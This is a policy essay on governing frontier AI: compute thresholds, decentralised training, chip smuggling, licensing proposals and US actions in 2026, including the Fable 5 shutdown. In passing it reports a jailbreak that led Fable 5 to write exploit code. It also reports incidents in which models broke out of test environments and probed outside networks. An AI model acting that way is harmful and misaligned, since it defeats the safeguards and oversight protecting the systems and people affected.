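A second set of rules covers the hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection joined them or they worked on the same job. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection, but owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

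Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 chips is well below the size they are confident of finding, so they would rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find smaller sites. They accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

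They say that hobbyists would not cross the lower threshold by accident. That is probably true of one person with one computer, but a university group with a modest grant could easily spend $21,000 on a training run. The group would then need written permission from the inspectors of two governments.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on cluster size is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on unmonitored chips. With 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each H100, a year of continuous work gives:

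16 × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

That is a fifth of 10^24, a fiftieth of 10^25 and a five-hundredth of 10^26. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 in two years rather than five, because they assume a less precise number format in which the H100 works faster.

Better methods quickly reduce the computation needed to match a given model. The next table shows how long the same 16 chips would need to match a model that takes 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train today, if algorithmic progress is 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess.

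| Compute needed today | Starting now | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 50 years | 5 years |

After one year of such progress, a year-long run on 16 chips would produce a model that now takes 2 × 10^24 operations to train, twice the threshold for the ban. The run itself would use only 2 × 10^23 operations, so it would need approval rather than be banned, but the chips would be very hard to find if the owner did not seek approval. At 3× a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same run would not match today's 10^24 until well into the second year. Gundlach and colleagues found that small runs may also miss some of the gains. The treaty states the limit in H100-equivalents, so faster chips would not weaken it, but better methods would, which is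 why the treaty would also restrict some AI research.

### Training spread over many sites

A cap on cluster size also assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways this could stop being true. In *distributed* training, one developer spreads a run over several of its own data centres. In *decentralised* training, many owners contribute chips over the internet.

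Inspectors would have little trouble detecting a large company's training run, even if it were distributed across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use about 80 times as much power as the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect.

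Decentralised training worries regulators more, because there may be no large site to find and no single owner who can stop the training. Chips normally exchange results after every step, which is far too much traffic for a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary. The resulting model is slightly worse for the same compute, and the gap grows with the number of participants. A network of 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

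Volunteers have already trained useful models like this. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. By the usual formula, the run took 2.6 × 10^22 operations, more than twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger training run, which used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. That is roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model scored 67.1% on a broad exam-style test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024.

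Covenant-72B was open to anyone in principle, but each of the roughly 20 participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. These are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a single participant would exceed the treaty's limit. A later run, Orion-100B, needed much less hardware. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, it trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. Together these chips have about the computing power of 15 H100s, just under the limit, but their combined memory is well over the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which exists for cases like this. In a full year, 48 such chips could do only about 2 × 10^23 operations, so Orion-100B holds a record for the size of the model rather than for compute.

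Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown by about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen this decade, because enough people would have to agree to contribute chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27. Growth has also been uneven. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, an earlier decentralised run.

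Volunteers therefore seem unlikely to reach a threshold of 10^26 for some years, though they may reach one of 10^24. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, a sceptic who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's networked computers. This seems wrong while decentralised training remains a thousandfold behind the frontier, but the paper concedes that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Stopping decentralised training would also mean losing its potential benefits. Kryś and colleagues point out that such training could let people train on private data without handing it over, and make AI less dependent on a few companies.

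### Running a model for longer

A training threshold also doesn't account for ability that a model gains after training, such as when a reasoning model computes for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing per answer improves performance about as much as five times as much pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computing per answer.

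This works much better for some jobs than others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and notes that with many techniques, further computing eventually adds nothing. The user also has to pay for the extra computing every time. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100 with 10,000 times the usual computing. That is too expensive for most everyday uses, but not for a few valuable ones. Someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software might pay it.

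*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold rule attaches a duty to computing done after training. Adding one would be awkward because it is unclear whose computing the law should count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organisations may run the same agent without knowing of one another, and that an agent may reuse results that another agent produced with a great deal of computing. *The Closing Window* suggests the gap may be less worrying, since a dangerous amount of computing per answer might need a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

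### Chips outside the records

All these controls depend on knowing where the chips are, and smuggling into China despite American export controls gives some idea of how many can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Earlier estimates by other groups were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch's.

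The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of those chips may never have reached China. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of the trade had been detected. It also estimated the total from the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, and got a similar result.

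Later evidence suggests the problem is at least this large. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. In November, the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million chips if all were recent models, or 2.1 million if all were older H200s. Either figure is above the top of Epoch's range, although SemiAnalysis's estimate may include chips that arrived during 2026.

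Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing such estimates with documented cases. The research group C4ADS, for instance, identified 50 diverted shipments in trade records, worth only $13.4 million in total. None of the smuggling figures includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice that is mostly legal.

For a treaty, the absolute number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled. The smuggled chips probably belong to many different buyers, which makes such a run harder, but a government that wanted one could try to gather them. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, so a country that starts keeping records late will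 have many more old chips to look for.

### Ways to repair a threshold

Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep up with progress of 10× a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^22 in four years. A rule that began by covering companies with $200 million to spend would then cover anyone with $21,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already describes 10^24 as the most cautious choice, and one that may create unnecessary burdens. The limit on hardware would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun rent a single server with that many. Eventually the rules would reach home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

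A relative threshold would move the other way. It might cover only runs within a factor of ten of the largest so far, which would put the line at 5 × 10^25 operations with Grok 4 as the largest. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, whereas under fixed thresholds that number keeps rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A relative threshold would place almost no burden on ordinary users of computing but, as Bernardi and colleagues pointed out, last year's dangerous models would drop out of the rules. Developers could also find it hard to tell whether the law covered them, since a competitor's secret run might have moved the line.

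The third repair is to test what models can do. Ord considers a partial version, in which the law would cover every model above 10^26 and also those above perhaps 10^24 whose developers had trained them to benefit from long computation. This would cover more of the right models, but the rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear lines. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be more accurate still, because it would catch dangerous models that took little compute and pass weak ones even if they took a lot.

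If only models above a compute threshold had to be tested, large developers would bear the expense, and most other people would notice only that some models arrived later or with fewer abilities. But small, efficient models would go untested, as would models fine-tuned on a rented server. If every model had to be tested, a student who adapted a free model to sort photographs would need a safety test before sharing it. Tests also come after at least some of the training, and by then somebody could copy the weights.

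## Licensing the developers of advanced AI

A safety test restrains a developer only if failing it has consequences. Under *developer licensing*, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, so a model that fails stays off the market. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. Most AI proposals before the United States Congress are weaker, because they let a developer go ahead unless an official blocks it. This difference matters most when the agency is slow, because licensing then delays safe and dangerous models alike, while under the weaker proposals developers can release both.

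### How a licence would work

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed licences and proposed a set of safety standards. The 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. Combining the two parts of their paper gives roughly this procedure:

1. *Trigger.* A developer that plans a training run above a compute threshold must apply.
2. *Application.* The developer assesses the risks of the planned model, shows that it can protect the weights from thieves, and sets up a register of safety incidents.
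3. *Testing.* During training and straight after it, the developer and outside experts check whether the model could, for example, help someone design a weapon. They also check whether it reliably does what its users intend.
4. *Decision.* The regulator allows the release, allows it with safeguards, or refuses.
5. *Monitoring.* The developer reports incidents and accepts inspections. It repeats the risk assessment if somebody finds a way to get more out of the model.
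6. *Withdrawal.* The regulator can fine a developer that breaks the rules or revoke its licence, as financial regulators do with banks.

The hardest part of licensing is deciding who should get a licence, because nobody has settled what counts as a pass. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI lacked a robust set of tests. They thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk work, and that requiring them for the models of the time might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

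The regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the center missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be weak if the center could not keep up with the evaluations. The institute suggested that, because there are only roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than private assessors, whose industry does not yet exist.

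### Permission to train, to release or to practise

A licence to release a model works like drug approval, with the advantage that the finished model can be tested. But it may come too late. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Developers also use new models internally before they sell them, and may never sell some of them.

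Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested a licence to train as a possible addition. The United States similarly requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft before a test flight. But a regulator can't examine a model before it is trained, so it has to judge the developer's plans and security instead.

Either kind of license could cover one model or a whole company. Licensing each model lets the regulator review every new one. A company-wide license saves paperwork, but a company that was careful with its last model may take more risks with the next.

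A third possibility is to license individuals. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people in the United States who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and security checks are meant to keep bad actors away from these materials. A similar licence for AI researchers would be the most literal way to control who may develop AI. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because researchers can read papers at home and rent eight chips by the hour, while pathogens are kept in laboratories that can check who comes in. Personal licences would be more practical for employees with access to a frontier model's weights, because their employer already controls that access. None of the bills described below would require personal licences.

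### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Anderljung and colleagues' paper, published in July, cites polls in which 52% and later 70% of respondents favoured government pre-approval of some AI systems. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition.

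Congress passed none of this. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost $1 million a day. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Of the recent bills, it comes closest to requiring a licence to release a model.

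The main bill in 2026 has been the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It develops one part of a longer draft that the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the most serious bipartisan effort yet to pass broad AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

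The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would license private evaluators of AI models. Only the largest developers would have to hire an evaluator, and nobody would need permission to train or release a model. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its assessments. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risks, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

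An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's training, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order would cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

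The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Evaluators would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The principle is sensible, but the test is vague, because two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model that speeds up drug research is worth a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe.

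In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It has the same thresholds for harm but makes a model harder to stop. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one on its own. The draft would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

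Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. In comments that appear in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials less emergency power and less room to write detailed rules. He added that someone who distrusted the president might want to limit those powers. Anthropic had some reason for distrust, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The company has since promised to revise the draft.

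Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says companies need to slow down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the main proposals. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or bodies they license, would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

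Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. His last principle, as described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), is close to a licence to train. It would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

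| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Energy Department | The law itself bars release until the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers only | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
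| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Government agencies or bodies they license | The government, through a defined procedure |

Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but does not see how to write a rule that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that the big developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

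### Three applicants under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for large and very large developers. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The table shows how the bill applies to a laboratory planning a training run of 10^26 operations, a university group planning one of 10^21, and a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model.

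| Applicant | Total compute (FLOP) | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that has spent $700 million | Just over 10^26 | Publish a report on the model; report serious incidents |
| Laboratory with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion | Just over 10^26 | The same, plus a published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Laboratory with $6 billion in revenue that has spent $12 billion | Just over 10^26 | All of these, plus a licensed evaluator |
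| University group | 10^21 | None |
| Firm fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | None |
| Firm fine-tuning an open model above 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Possibly the same as the first laboratory |

A training run of exactly 10^26 operations would fall just outside the bill, but the laboratory's own fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the bill would cover the finished model. The run would cost about $208 million at the prices used earlier. A laboratory that could barely afford it would be in the lowest tier and could train and release a frontier model without any outside test. A start-up that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money but had nothing on sale could do the same, because the higher tiers depend on revenue as well as spending. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend either model, but might not learn of the danger in time.

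Even a large developer would not have to publish its safety framework until at least 90 days after it first qualified as one. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about that long on 32,000 chips, so a first-time developer could finish training before its framework was due. Under a true licence to train, it would have to satisfy the regulator before it started.

The bill would exempt the university group, whose run would cost about $2,100 and use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. This is the right result for most projects of that size, but the threshold would also exempt a small model that designs proteins or pathogens. A model that specialized would be exempt even above the 10^26 threshold, because the bill covers only models with a wide range of uses. Anderljung and colleagues also left narrow models out of their definition, and suggested more targeted rules for them.

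The small firm's legal position depends on which model it starts from. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the threshold, so the firm could fine-tune it freely, even to remove its safeguards. If the firm started from an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the bill would add the original computing to the firm's own. Read literally, the bill could treat a company that had spent $21 on fine-tuning as a frontier developer. Officials could probably spare such a company most of the paperwork when they define which modifications count as substantial.

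The most serious gap is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As methods improve, models as capable as those the bill covers today would need less compute and drop below the threshold, and their developers would have no duties under the bill.

### How much time a licence would buy

The best-known case against licensing is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for licences, so a government would have to watch data centres to catch them. As training became cheaper, it would have to watch more people. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, had cost under $1 million to train. Licensing would therefore gain governments "a few years" at most.

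The argument about evasion is weak for the largest runs, because inspectors would probably find a site large enough for 10^26 operations. It is much stronger for a run of 10^24 operations, which costs about $2 million.

Kapoor and Narayanan may have overestimated how much time licensing would gain. If the United States had required a licence to train models with more than 10^26 operations from the start of 2025, Grok 4, which came out that July, would have needed one. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months and would not have needed a licence, even under the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic suggested in June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reports. Anyone could download Kimi K2.5, and its developer was in China, so an American regulator could not have refused it a licence anyway.

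Supporters usually answer such objections by proposing a high threshold and an exemption for small developers, and by arguing that even a short delay is valuable. But the high threshold and the exemption make a delay harder to achieve, because efficient models that fall below the threshold would end it. A lower threshold would cover many more people, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, complained that it could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

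A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them repairing software, as in Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. But delay at home also gives foreign competitors time. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a large part of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. He would protect the American lead by tightening export controls, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, guarding model weights and stopping distillation. Judging by the smuggling figures, tightening export controls will be difficult.

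### Who ends up with the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service such as a chatbot. People inside the company still have the full version, which they can modify, study and use to build better models, so their advantage grows.

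Others will then try to get the full model through theft, bribery or jobs at the company, while large firms and governments can train their own. Howard feared that only the very rich and the unscrupulous would have access to the most powerful technology. The licensing board, which decides who else may have it, might become the most powerful group in the world.

Much of this gap has appeared without any licence. Companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased, both to protect commercial secrets and because they worry about safety, and use them to speed up their own research. A licence that covered only release would widen the gap, because the company could go on using a model while everyone else waited for a decision. Rules on internal use, like Amodei's waiting period, would narrow it a little, but only by slowing the company down, not by giving anyone else access.

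Howard proposed regulating the use of AI instead of its development. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone who wanted to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and perhaps pass a safety check. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument is harder to accept now than it was in 2023. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists incidents from 2026 in which models broke out of test environments and probed outside networks. Testing is a kind of use, but a rule about sensitive infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, would not have covered it.

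Kapoor and Narayanan were more concerned with competition. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Here too, market forces have caused much of the concentration. Few developers had reached the frontier by 2025, although none of the American ones had needed a licence. The high cost of training is a simpler explanation than regulation.

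Below the frontier there is still plenty of competition, largely because companies publish their models' weights. A licence that covered those releases could do the damage that Kapoor and Narayanan predicted, and might also face a constitutional challenge. The FRONTIER Act would not cover them, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the Act's spending thresholds are meant to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Licence fees would hardly matter to a developer with $200 million to spend on one training run, but a refusal or a six-month wait for a decision could ruin it.

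### Who writes the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licences in 2023 as an example, and Howard noted that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with links to OpenAI and Google. Amodei's outline has revived the charge. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

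One complaint is that big companies want strict rules to keep out rivals. There is little evidence for this in the current proposals, since both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework place their heaviest duties on companies that already earn or spend a great deal. A newcomer would have lighter duties than Anthropic, at least until it grew.

Anthropic's October draft gives more support to the other complaint, that companies want weak rules for themselves. The draft let developers pay their own evaluators, set no common standard for licensing evaluators, and did not let officials stop a model without a judge. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. These weaknesses don't prove bad faith, because the draft would still bind Anthropic more than current federal law does. But a company that expects to be evaluated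 should not be the main author of the evaluator's rules.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that regulation can strengthen established companies and that an agency short of expertise is easy for industry to capture. They suggested independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and a waiting period before officials may take jobs in the industry. The FRONTIER Act adds rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on their independence. But each very large developer still hires its own evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason not to upset their clients. Government testers would avoid that problem, but they would answer to an administration that might favour some companies.

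## The controls that governments have imposed so far

In December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union or China required developers to get permission before training a model. China expects companies to get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used a private letter to force Anthropic's two most capable models off the market.

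| Rule | Whom it covers | What triggers it | Permission beforehand? | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework (August 2026) | Developers of closed models that choose to take part | State-of-the-art abilities and a national security risk, neither clearly defined | No | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Any company that gets a letter | The Commerce Department's judgement | Yes, to serve the people the letter names | Commerce Department |
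| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Offering a model; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | No, but the largest models need a notice | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Training above 10^26 FLOP | No | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Training above 10^26 FLOP | No | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
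| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | A service able to influence public opinion | Yes, in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China |

### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. American policy changed on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies must develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

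The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Officials would help to choose those partners. One clause says that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed permits without a statute, and the order cites none.

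The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, which might attract hackers. Participation was already high, though. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, five leading companies had been giving the government early access before the order, and only Meta had held out.

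### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had only ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

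The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

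On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available to customers worldwide again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

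Anthropic made concessions in return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests then go to a weaker model. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests. A licence might well include conditions like these, but the two sides negotiated them in private, so another developer could not look them up.

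### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. On 26 June, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying that the government had asked for a limited launch instead of the open one OpenAI had planned. Kundu's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that Altman had told staff that officials would approve customers case by case.

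The government cleared the GPT-5.6 models for a broad launch on 8 July, and they were public by the next day. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to pass through such a process. The delay lasted only about two weeks, and OpenAI had agreed to it. But its main competitor's best models were switched off at the time, so OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence that companies can freely refuse.

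### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a *deemed export*. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign colleague there.

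A hosted model fits these categories badly because its weights stay on the company's servers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that users abroad get "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Officials could answer that access is what matters, because a foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a power company doesn't need the weights if it can send requests to the model. On this view, giving the service access resembles teaching it a controlled skill.

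The comparison with teaching is weak in one respect. The engineer's colleague learns how to carry out the process, while someone who asks Fable to repair a program learns almost nothing about how to build Fable. But a competitor can learn from Fable's answers through distillation, and an answer might contain controlled information, such as a weapon design. So there is a reasonable case for treating some uses as exports, but a much weaker one for treating every use by every foreigner that way.

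The Commerce Department's past practice also counts against the broad reading. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. This is partly why Chinese companies can legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. An earlier rule, from January 2025, controlled the export of closed AI models' weights but left open how remote use would be classified. The government stopped enforcing it that May, although the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nobody formally removed it from the regulations.

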